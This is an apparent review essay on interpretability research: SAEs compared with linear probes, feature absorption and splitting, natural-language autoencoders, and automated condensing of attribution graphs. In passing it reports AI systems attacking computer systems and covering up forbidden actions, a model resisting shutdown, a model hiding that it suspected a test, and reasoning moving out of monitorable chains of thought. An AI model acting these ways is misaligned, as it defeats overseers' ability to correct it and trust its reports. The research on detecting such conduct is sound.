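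Nanda and colleagues give several reasons for abandoning reverse-engineering. Dictionaries still have large errors, which show no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the part did. Current models also write long chains of thought, use tools and choose words partly at random, which makes the computation harder to trace. Models designed to be readable are still far too expensive at the scale of the best models.

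These reasons rest on the team's guess that networks contain some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Interpretability has done well with the legible structure but made little progress on the tail. The team is willing to leave the tail unexplained, so its explanations can be short.

### Harmful intent, with and without a dictionary

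DeepMind's doubts about SAEs came largely from comparing them with linear probes. A linear probe detects a single feature by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector, using weights learned from labelled examples.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind trained both kinds of detector to recognise users who were asking for something harmful. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model from Google. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, texts designed to get round a model's safety training. They also made some alarming prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts. For a test on unfamiliar data, they used 3,850 prompts with different jailbreaks and different ways of making alarming prompts harmless.

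SAE probes coped worse with new jailbreaks than probes that didn't use SAEs. The team had expected them to do better, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should have less room to pick up accidental patterns.

The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where the score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe using a single latent could not fit the training prompts. Probes using about 20 latents could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

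Part of the problem was that the SAEs had lost relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on activations rebuilt by the original SAE, the probe scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts, ranking about one pair in twenty in the wrong order instead of about one in a thousand.

Smith and colleagues are unsure what else went wrong. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do poorly. The dictionary may have missed some of the concepts or learned them badly. It may also have represented the accidental patterns as clearly as the meaningful ones, so that using only a few latents did not guard against the accidental ones. The team did not think this result alone justified changing direction, but together with similar results from elsewhere it led them to put less work into SAEs.

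### More datasets, and a few exceptions

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of the other comparisons, with 113 classification datasets. It looked at conditions in which ordinary probes might have trouble: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. For each dataset, it used held-out examples to pick the best of several standard methods, then added SAE probes to the choices and checked whether the final classifier improved. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them did not help consistently.

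Somebody building a detector needs to know whether having the SAE available makes the detector better. This is a fairer question than whether SAEs ever beat other methods, because with 113 datasets, a method that is no better than the alternatives will still come first on some of them by luck.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the study, the team also warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. Newer SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active latents, which is the measure DeepMind had spent months improving.

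Some results favor SAEs. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology, because they took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt before training the classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that this method can beat a probe on a single token, but does not consistently beat a probe that can also use the whole prompt. Nanda and colleagues point to a later study in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information such as names and addresses, but were worse when the data was only in English.

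None of these results rules out a task on which SAEs clearly win. But SAEs take a lot of computation to train, and Smith and colleagues argue that if they were a big step forward, it shouldn't be this hard to find convincing cases where they beat simpler methods.

### Concepts nobody thought to look for

All of these tests favour the probe, because somebody had already named the concept and collected labelled examples of it. Kenny Peng and colleagues raise this objection in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They argue that the distinction in the title separates the disappointing results from the promising ones. Nanda (2025) makes the same distinction in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. SAEs did well when researchers wanted unexpected hypotheses, but lost to probes and steering vectors when they already roughly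 knew the concept they wanted.

In an early version of the harmful-intent experiment, for example, one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts appeared to respond to question marks. The team looked at the data and found that the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. A linear probe could have relied on the same difference without anybody noticing. The team cleaned the data before the final comparison, where the linear probe beat the SAE with a near-perfect score, but that result depended partly on the SAE having exposed the problem.

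In a project on why models make things up, researchers found some SAE latents that were active on the names of people and things the model knew facts about, and others that were active on unfamiliar names. By changing these latents, they could make the model invent facts instead of saying it didn't know, or make it decline to answer simple questions. Nobody had been searching for latents that affect refusals, so the effect is better evidence than if the researchers had tried thousands of directions until one worked.

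But simple methods can sometimes discover things too. Kantamneni and colleagues found accidental patterns in datasets by training an ordinary probe and reading the texts that activated it most. Training the probe requires labels for some concept, but not for the pattern itself. An SAE has a clearer advantage when researchers have no labels and only a vague worry that something is wrong.

Discovery is also harder to score than detection. Measuring how much a tool missed requires knowing what was there to find, so researchers often train a hidden goal into a model and ask others to uncover it.

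### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to fully understand neural networks by decomposing them. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) says that this has changed substantially over the past year. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is concentrating on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words, and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It is also continuing basic science on how models think and how the effects of training generalise.

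One reason is a series of incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody had to work out why. Another is that attempts to shape a model's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, so the team wants to predict what a given kind of training will do.

The reason most relevant to the choice of tools is that researchers may be less able to rely on the chain of thought. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey expects researchers to need methods that examine activations directly.

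Changes in models complicate the advice to begin with simple methods. Reading the chain of thought was enough to explain why Gemini resisted shutdown in 2025. If later models do more of their reasoning outside the chain of thought, reading it will explain less, and a tool that looks inside the model will become more valuable even if it hasn't improved. Researchers therefore need to repeat comparisons between tools when the models change.

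### Explanations written in English

Anthropic's own work now includes a very different kind of explanation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a system that writes a description of a model's activations in ordinary language. It has two parts, each of which starts as a copy of the model under study:

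1. The activation verbalizer receives an activation vector and writes a text about it.
2. The activation reconstructor receives only the text and tries to reproduce the vector.

The team trained the two together by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when the rebuilt vector was close to the original. Because a natural language autoencoder (NLA) has to describe the activations in words, rather than with a few latents as an SAE does, nobody needs to label a dictionary or work out what a combination of 200 latents means.

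The training doesn't directly reward true explanations. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "Rome" whenever the activations represented Paris, and the reconstructor learned to decode "Rome" as Paris. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the explanation was false. Starting both parts from a model that already uses words in their ordinary senses should make such a private code less likely, but it doesn't rule it out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts became more informative during training on all three of the Claude models they tested. For example, the texts mentioned a user's occupation when the model could have inferred it from the conversation.

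The researchers also used NLAs before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They checked these cases with independent methods.

The checks are necessary because the verbalizer often makes things up. Anthropic found that its NLAs did so between 35 and 75 per cent of the time. The reconstruction objective may encourage this, since plausible guesses that are right often enough can bring the rebuilt vector closer to the original. A verbalizer is also powerful enough to add information that the activations do not contain, which a linear probe cannot do. Results also depend on the layer, and one NLA at a badly chosen layer missed misbehaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The technical report therefore recommends NLAs mainly for suggesting hypotheses. On its website, Anthropic describes the work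 as turning Claude's thoughts into text, which makes NLAs sound more reliable than the report's recommendation implies.

An NLA's explanation is short enough for anybody to read in seconds, but the verbalizer that produces it is about as large and opaque as the model being explained, and no list of steps shows how it arrived at the text. An attribution graph takes hours to read, but a researcher can trace each of its edges back to a calculation.

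### Should people trust complicated tools less?

Some researchers conclude from NLAs that the more complicated a tool is, the less people should trust its output. They admit that validation matters most. Biologists trust AlphaFold, a very complicated AI system that predicts protein shapes, because they can check its predictions against shapes measured in a laboratory. But the most important safety questions, such as whether a model is secretly working against its developers, have no such measurements yet, and until they do, complexity is a reasonable warning sign.

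Others reply that simple tools mislead people too. One researcher read the attention weights of a small model that writes text one character at a time, and concluded that it had learned how quotation marks and brackets pair up. A few test sentences showed that it tracked only the latest bracket, not how deeply the brackets were nested. Reading attention weights is a very simple method, and a quick experiment helped more in this case than a better tool would have.

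*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) further supports this reply. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis tested a great many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for chance, so it found some that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Probes, SAEs and even causal experiments can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives.

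The second group seems right about claims that lead to a prediction. If an NLA reports that a model thinks it is being tested, researchers can remove the clues that suggest a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Once the claim passes this check, how it arose no longer matters much. The rule about complexity is still useful where nobody can think of such an experiment, which may be the case when the question is whether a model is scheming or deliberately doing badly on a test.

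The time each check takes also matters. A tool that is wrong half the time is well worth using if a wrong answer wastes only a minute. If each check takes a week, a slower tool that is usually right may save time overall.

### Rewarding what works today

In a comment on the DeepMind post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different worry in defense of basic research. He argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how useful their theories would be, especially before they had developed them. Ngo thinks that asking for useful results within ten years turns people away from the open-ended curiosity that such work needs.

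*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also argues that interpretability research requires work that ordinary methods don't, but task-based tests score both on the same results. The projects that survive are then the ones that beat a benchmark, which may not be the ones that produced the most understanding. By this argument, NLAs fail because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and because the verbalizer may invent the thoughts that people are using it to monitor.

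Nanda and colleagues accept much of this. They think the largest discoveries may well come from undirected work, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it the field should do. They claim only that the field already does too much of it, because researchers enjoy it. They encourage exploration too, but recommend stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that would show whether an insight is real. Lindsey's group works more loosely. It spent a month or two studying what a model's "Assistant" character is before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it, and only then looked for uses. Nanda and colleagues think that choosing a task at the start might have been unproductive.

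A proxy can also stop working without anybody noticing. A lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it should lie would do well on some current tests but fail on a model that lies more carefully. The DeepMind team advises researchers to keep looking for such failures, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the team's proposal, objects that the proposal doesn't specify when or how to look, or who should do it.

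The linear probe for harmful intent learned from thousands of labelled prompts, which people can write because they know what a harmful request looks like. Nobody can collect thousands of confirmed examples of a future model hiding its plans. When the best available proxy is very poor, Nanda and colleagues usually prefer to wait until models are capable enough to provide a better one. For example, they think detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words is extremely important but too hard to study productively now. Basic researchers would rather use that time to look for principles that apply to models that reason in either words or vectors, since a company that starts looking only once vector-reasoning models exist may have to deploy them before it finds any.

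## Whether wider dictionaries find more of the model or split it into fragments

Anthropic got millions of latents by widening its dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. If each latent represents something the model uses, the explanation is long because the model is complicated. But SAE training rewards only accurate reconstruction and low total activity, and many narrow latents can sometimes do better on both than one broad latent, even if the model has only the broad concept.

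The evidence suggests that wider dictionaries both recover information that narrower ones miss and split concepts that narrower ones already captured.

### Feature splitting

Feature splitting happens when a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. A latent for mathematics might split into latents for algebra and geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One latent responded to words starting with a capital L and another to words starting with a lower-case l. The researchers don't consider this a problem in itself, because both latents are easy to recognise.

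Other splits are less helpful. *Interpretability as Compression* mentions an SAE with dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts. Splitting can even happen when the data has no finer structure to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with only two clusters. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined penalty for error and activity than the best dictionary of two latents.

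In theory, splitting can continue until the dictionary has one latent per data point. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, considers an ideal dictionary with no limit on its width. The objective penalizes total activity, and one latent pointing straight at a data point needs less activity than two that rebuild it together. The best dictionary needs fewer latents if some points lie in the same direction or are too small to be worth encoding, but the objective doesn't make it stop at the number of concepts in the model.

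However, wider dictionaries also capture information that smaller ones miss. Patrick Leask and colleagues added latents from a large dictionary to a smaller one trained on the same activations. Adding all the latents unlike any in the smaller dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by about 10 per cent.

They also trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents from a GPT-2 dictionary. It accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in those directions, using about four shared parts per latent. In similar work that Chanin and colleagues cite, a latent for Einstein broke down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The Einstein latent may be convenient, but it doesn't show that the model has a separate unit for Einstein.

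Readable labels aren't enough to tell whether a wider dictionary finds more of the model or splits it into fragments. Korznikov and colleagues kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated test of how well descriptions predict when latents are active, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

### Why a dog latent can switch off an animal latent

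Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. In absorption, a latent seems to represent a general concept but is inactive in some cases where the concept is present, because a more specific latent makes its contribution instead.

Suppose a model represents "animal" as the direction (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1). Text about a cat gives the activations (1, 0), and text about a dog gives (1, 1) because every dog is an animal. The obvious dictionary has a latent for each direction. In an absorbing dictionary, the dog latent has the direction (1, 1), so it also supplies the animal part. The animal latent's strength is the first activation minus the second, or zero if that is negative, so it is active for cats but not for dogs.

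| | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active on cat text | Animal | Animal |
| Active on dog text | Animal and dog | Dog only |
| Direction of the dog latent | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty on cat text | 1 | 1 |
| Sparsity penalty on dog text | 2 | 1.41 |

The penalty here is each active latent's strength times the length of its direction, before multiplying by λ. If 5 per cent of tokens are about dogs and 15 per cent are about other animals, absorption lowers the average penalty from 0.25 to about 0.22 with no loss of accuracy. Training can also reach absorption gradually, because moving even a small part of the animal direction into the dog latent lowers the penalty.

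Someone who looked at the texts that most activate the animal latent would see cats, horses and cows, and would reasonably label it "animal". If the latent then failed to activate on a passage about a dog, they might conclude that the passage does not mention an animal.

The two directions in this example are perpendicular, so superposition is not the cause. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training a four-latent SAE on four artificial features with perpendicular directions. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature appeared only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one and still recovered the other two.

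Dorrell proves more generally that in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another one is. Dorrell also checked every pair among 3,700 latents in an SAE for GPT-2 and found none that broke the conditions for an optimum on text like the training data. An SAE like this would turn a hierarchy in the model into separate categories, so finding no hierarchies among its latents is not evidence that the model has none. Some pairs did break the conditions on code and on French and German Wikipedia. For example, a latent for French loan words in English text was active across much of French Wikipedia. Relationships between latents on one kind of text may therefore not hold on another.

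### Measured rates of absorption

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in real models using the first letter of a word, because the correct answers are known. They trained linear probes to detect each letter in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, compared the probes with the SAE latents, and found that no SAE matched the probes.

One latent seemed to detect words starting with S but was inactive on "short", where another latent that responded to forms of that word was active instead. The second latent's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first's, but it was about five times as strong on "short" as the first latent is when active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching the second latent off sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter. Switching it off did almost no harm when just its S component had been removed first,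 so the model was getting the first letter from that component.

Among words whose letter a probe identifies correctly, the absorption rate is the share in which the letter's own latents are all inactive and a single other latent supplies the letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of open ones. Average rates reached about 35 per cent, and were higher in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000. They were also higher when fewer latents were active at once.

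SAEBench, a benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries, found the same trade-off. Shi and colleagues report that increasing the width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated labelling for all seven SAE designs but worsened absorption for all except Matryoshka, a nested design.

The rates are rough because the measure depends on thresholds that the team set by hand, and nobody has estimated how often it produces false positives. It also misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed concept or the main latent is only weakened, so the team thinks it probably underestimates the problem. First letters are also unusually prone to absorption, since each letter covers thousands of words that might have their own latents, so the rate for a concept such as deception could be quite different.

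No single dictionary width avoids both absorption and hedging. A narrow dictionary avoids some absorption but causes hedging, the opposite error, in which one latent merges several concepts that often appear together.

### Concepts that vary continuously

Some concepts, such as temperature and colour, vary continuously and have no natural boundaries at which to split them. Models can represent such a concept as a feature manifold, a curve or surface in the space of activations. The days of the week, for instance, can form a circle. Each latent has only one direction, so an SAE has to cover the circle with several latents, each active on part of it, which is called tiling.

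Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as dozens of latents divided the circle into smaller arcs. In a real SAE, latents used this way can't be used for anything else. If the circular concept is very common, dividing it further may reduce the average loss more than adding a rare concept the dictionary lacks.

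In their mathematical model, the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a concept covered by n latents is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary a thousand times as wide finds only about 160 times as many concepts.

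The team also ran a simulation in which only the most common concept was a manifold and each of the others needed one latent. When β was far below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts, and the other 97 million latents tiled the manifold.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, because they don't know α or β for a real model. They also trained SAEs on artificial manifolds where a concept's strength varied as well as its position. These SAEs did not tile the manifolds, and extra latents soon stopped helping. If real manifolds are like this, tiling may not be a serious problem.

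Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved representations, or manifolds, of age, temperature, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. The curves affect the model's behaviour, since moving the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" also changed its answers gradually. All five SAE designs they tested spread each manifold over far more latents than it has dimensions. For the manifold of years, most of the dictionaries had some latents that responded to the decade and others that responded to the last digit.

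Each of these latents marks a real region of something the model uses, but a person reading them one at a time would not see how they fit together. Bhalla and colleagues recovered some of the groups automatically by checking which latents tended to be active together and which almost never were. This separated the latents for colours, days and temperature, while comparing the latents' directions did not. Some of the extra length can therefore be removed after training if the SAE has captured the whole manifold.

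### The coastline test

If the number of features kept growing with the size of the dictionary, the count would reflect the dictionary more than the model. The measured length of a coastline grows in a similar way when the ruler gets shorter, because a shorter ruler follows smaller bays. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of features keeps growing, using a network whose task was completely known.

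They calculated the effective number of features instead of counting latents directly. This number is e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and pᵢ is each latent's share of all the activity in the dictionary. Four equally active latents count as four features, but if one of them accounts for nearly all the activity, the total is close to one.

Whether the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew depended on the sparsity penalty. It levelled off at a strength of 0.1 or more. At 0.01 it kept rising at every width tested, which the researchers attribute to features splitting. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. A feature count can therefore be stable, but only if researchers choose a suitable penalty.

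The network was tiny, with 64 hidden neurons, and learned three tasks, each of which was to tell whether four bits contained an odd number of ones. The widest dictionary had 1,024 latents, while Anthropic's widest had about 33,000 times as many. The measure also gives rare latents little weight. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 latents were active but the effective count was only 5,600. A dictionary could therefore gain thousands of rare fragments without changing the effective count much.

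A stable count also doesn't show that the features are the right ones. Bereska and colleagues made each latent read and write along the same direction. This rules out the absorbing dictionary in the animal example, where the animal latent reads (1, −1) but writes (1, 0). Large SAEs such as those for Claude 3 Sonnet learn the read and write directions separately, and a stronger sparsity penalty can encourage absorption in them.

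On a larger scale, the parameter decomposition of a small language model passed a comparable test that transcoders failed.

### What an additional latent costs in bits

Researchers can ask whether adding latents shortens the description of the model's activations, instead of asking which latents are real. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey measure the description's length by imagining that one person has to send the activations to another. For each active latent, the sender must specify which one it is and how strongly it is active. If L of the D available latents are active and each strength takes B bits, the message needs about L × (B + log₂ D) bits.

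They apply this to an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of which are active on an average token, and allow 7 bits for each activation strength. At the sparse extreme, the dictionary would have one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and only one would be active at a time.

| Code | Entries available | Entries sent per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | 768 | 5,376 |
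| SAE | 25,000 | 65 | 1,405 |
| SAE of twice the width | 50,000 | 65 | 1,470 |
| One entry per possible sequence | 50,257¹²⁸ | 1 | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last code because it multiplies the 1,999 bits needed to name the entry by 7, although its formula adds 7. The SAE's message is the shortest with either figure. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because its code loses about 7 per cent of the variance and the other two lose none.

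Doubling the width adds one bit per active latent, or 65 bits per token. If the wider dictionary could rebuild the activations equally well with 62 active latents instead of 65, its message would be slightly shorter, but it would also have 25,000 more directions to store and label. Storage matters little over a large dataset, because the sender transmits the dictionary only once. At 8 bits per number, the original dictionary takes about 154 million bits, and its shorter messages save that many bits within about 39,000 tokens. But doubling the number of latents doubles the number of labels a person has to check, however large the dataset is.

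The same calculation can show when a split is worthwhile. Suppose two properties each appear on 10 per cent of tokens, independently, so they appear together on 1 per cent. With one latent for each property, an average of 0.20 latents are active per token. Adding a third latent for the combination, and switching the other two off when it is active, reduces this to 0.19, so the split makes the code sparser. But coding each latent separately takes 0.94 bits per token with two latents and 0.95 with three, so the split also makes the description longer. If the properties appeared together on 8 per cent of tokens, three latents would take 0.69 bits, and the split would be worth making.

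Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this approach on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs that were equally accurate. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. Wider, sparser SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while SAEs with many active latents had latents that looked like tiny fragments.

### Blocks instead of single directions

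If a concept is a curve or a surface, larger units might make the description shorter. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single latents with blocks of several directions. Training limits how many blocks are active at once but lets activations vary freely within each active block. One block could then contain the whole circle of the days of the week, and the position on the circle would give the day.

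Grouping latents into blocks saves bits because the message only has to name the block, not each latent. Picking four latents out of 10,000 takes about 49 bits, while picking one block of four out of 2,500 takes about 11. Larger blocks need more numbers to give the position within the block, so past some size they stop being worthwhile.

On DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, blocks gave shorter descriptions than an ordinary SAE at every width and sparsity tested. The best block size was two to four directions. Even when blocks could use up to sixteen directions, the average block used about three. In the image classifier InceptionV1, where neurons and SAE latents each respond to a narrow range of curve orientations, a single block covered every orientation.

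This is good evidence that SAEs had split a concept that the network represents as a whole. But it comes from vision models, where continuous properties such as angle and lighting are very common. Language models also represent some concepts as manifolds, but blocks may help less there if most of their concepts are more like separate words and facts.

### What wider dictionaries still leave out

Dictionaries with millions of latents still lose information that the model needs. Researchers measure this loss by replacing the real activations with an SAE's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model predicts text. Many papers report the result as "loss recovered", which compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. If the original loss is 2, the loss with the SAE is 3 and the loss with zeros is 13, the SAE has recovered 10 of the 11 points, or 91 per cent.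 The score is high even though a rise from 2 to 3 is a severe loss of ability for a language model.

Bushnaq suggested measuring the damage an SAE does to a model by how much training compute a model without an SAE would need to reach the same loss. By this measure, the best result Bushnaq knew of among the SAEs of 2024 was OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, which left the model performing as if it had been trained with a tenth of the compute. Bushnaq guessed that most others left the equivalent of 1 to 10 per cent of the compute. These figures are for an SAE at one layer, and replacing several layers could do more damage. The figures are also uncertain because they rely on an estimate of how loss falls with compute. One commenter argued that an SAE could still be useful even if it reduced performance this much.

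The 2026 parameter decomposition kept the equivalent of 12 per cent of the original model's training, but the methods and models differ too much for this to show a trend.

Newer work on SAEs mostly reports the share of variance in the activations left unexplained. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Joshua Engels and colleagues fitted this share as 0.186 + 2.708/D^0.317, where D is the number of latents. By this formula, widening the dictionary from about 16,000 latents to about a million reduces the unexplained share from 31 to 22 per cent, and no width brings it below 18.6 per cent. That floor is an extrapolation, and a different kind of dictionary might get below it. Shi and colleagues note that larger dictionaries tend to make their biggest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the extra latents help little with the hardest tokens. Training data may be another limit. *Scaling Laws for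 SAE Training Data* (2026) models the joint effects of dictionary width and the diversity of the activations used for training.

Better reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on them. Two common designs explained about two-thirds of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions. A top-k SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions in the same setting, so the choice of design can matter far more than the width.

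### Nested dictionaries

The best-tested remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which contains several dictionaries of increasing width. Each dictionary includes all the latents of the one before and is trained to reconstruct the activations on its own.

In the animal example, the smallest dictionary might have room for the animal latent but not the dog latent. It still has to rebuild the animal part of text about dogs, so the animal latent must be active on that text. When the next dictionary adds a dog latent, it needs to supply only what is specific to dogs.

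At 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of SAEBench's eight measures, although their reconstruction was only average for their sparsity. A later audit found two of the eight measures unreliable and recommended dropping them. It did not check the absorption measure, which matters most here.

In a Matryoshka SAE, the researcher chooses the sizes of the nested dictionaries, so a tidy hierarchy of latents may reflect that choice rather than the model. The smallest dictionaries might also merge related concepts because they are so narrow. Each latent still has only one direction, so a Matryoshka SAE would have to split the days of the week across several latents, as an ordinary SAE does.

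## Whether a large attribution graph can be condensed and still hold

Researchers who accept long explanations usually plan to simplify them later, so their position depends on whether the simplification works. They simplify attribution graphs by grouping nodes with similar roles into supernodes. A graph with eight supernodes is easy to read, but it explains the model only if each group does what its label suggests.

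Some researchers have tested whether the labels in a condensed graph fit its nodes, and some have compared its groups of nodes with groups made by an expert. Neither test shows that the condensed graph still explains the model, because a label can be clear, and experts can agree on it, without it being true. Testing that requires changing a group's activations and checking whether the model's output changes as the label predicts.

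### Grouping nodes by hand

Lindsey and colleagues condensed the Dallas graph by hand. They labelled each latent based on the texts that activated it, grouped the latents, and tested the groups by intervention. Researchers who follow this procedure also look at which output words each latent promotes.

Since annotating a graph takes an hour or two, a thousand graphs would keep one person busy for six months to a year.

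Experts who condense a graph by hand leave most of it out. A hand-made version of the Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B, hosted on Neuronpedia, groups 21 latents into five supernodes. An automatic method that started from the same prompt still had 1,182 latents to consider after some pruning.

### Sorting latents by their response to new prompts

That method is probe prompting, first posted in November 2025. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, replaced the researcher's judgement with fixed rules:

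1. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original one, such as "A state in the United States is Texas".
2. A program records where each latent is most active on these prompts.
3. Fixed thresholds assign each latent a role. It may detect one particular word, respond to several related words, respond diffusely to a context, or promote a word that the model is about to write.
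4. Latents with the same role and the same name form a supernode.

One latent shows why a single prompt is not enough to label a latent. On the Dallas prompt it was most active on "is", so it might have detected only that word. On the other prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", but always just before the word "capital". Under the rules, it was therefore labelled as a latent that makes the model say "capital".

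For the Dallas prompt, the rules put 458 of the 1,182 latents into eight supernodes and left out the rest. Processing one prompt took 14 to 24 minutes on a single chip.

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups causally. To turn a question about Indiana into one about Minnesota, they suppressed the Indiana groups, amplified the Minnesota groups, and checked whether the model named Saint Paul. For comparison, they repeated the intervention with random latents from outside the labelled groups, using as many in each layer as in the original test.

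| Question | Pairs tested | Success with labelled groups | Success with random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a US state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author who created a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

They also tried the most influential latents in the graph, regardless of label, matching the total influence of the labelled groups. On the state capitals, these succeeded only 4.2 per cent of the time. So the groups worked because of what their latents represent, not because those latents were influential.

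The success rates are best cases, because the team counted a pair as a success if any attempt succeeded. For each pair, they tried seven combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked. A researcher with one attempt would succeed less often. The random latents also had several attempts, so the extra attempts do not explain the gap between them and the groups.

In three of the four domains, intervening on the random latents weakened the original answer more than intervening on the labelled groups did, although it didn't move the model towards any particular new answer. Damaging a network almost anywhere can make its answer less likely, so an experiment that only suppresses a group is weaker evidence than one that tests a prediction of the new answer.

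Birardi and Paulo compared their automatic groups with the ones a person had made by hand for the Dallas graph. They used Dallas as the target for questions about the other 49 states. The model answered "Austin" in 40 cases with the automatic groups for the target and in 38 with the human ones. The person had grouped only 21 latents, so for this test at least, a much shorter explanation worked about as well.

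A successful swap shows that the groups contain latents that control the answer, but not that every arrow between the groups is right. Birardi and Paulo do not claim to have identified the full mechanism. Their experiments used one small model and only questions that require two steps of factual recall.

### Grouping by causes and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the interpretation of the neuron circuits they had traced earlier. They describe each neuron by an attribution profile, which records how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely output.

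An algorithm then groups neurons whose input and output profiles are both similar. It combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.5 but their harmonic mean is 0.18, so the algorithm tends to keep them apart. Separating them matters because neurons that respond to the same words can push the answer in opposite directions.

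Language models write a description of each group. Another model then predicts the group's profile from the description, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real profiles. Arora and colleagues compared this system with an expert on eight groups that people had already made for the Dallas circuit. For descriptions of the inputs, the model scored 0.77 and the expert 0.78. For descriptions of the outputs, the model scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The comparison measures only how well the descriptions fit, and it favours the model, which could submit the best of 20 attempts and was scored by another model.

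The team then ran causal tests. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Switching off most other groups had little effect on the top answers.

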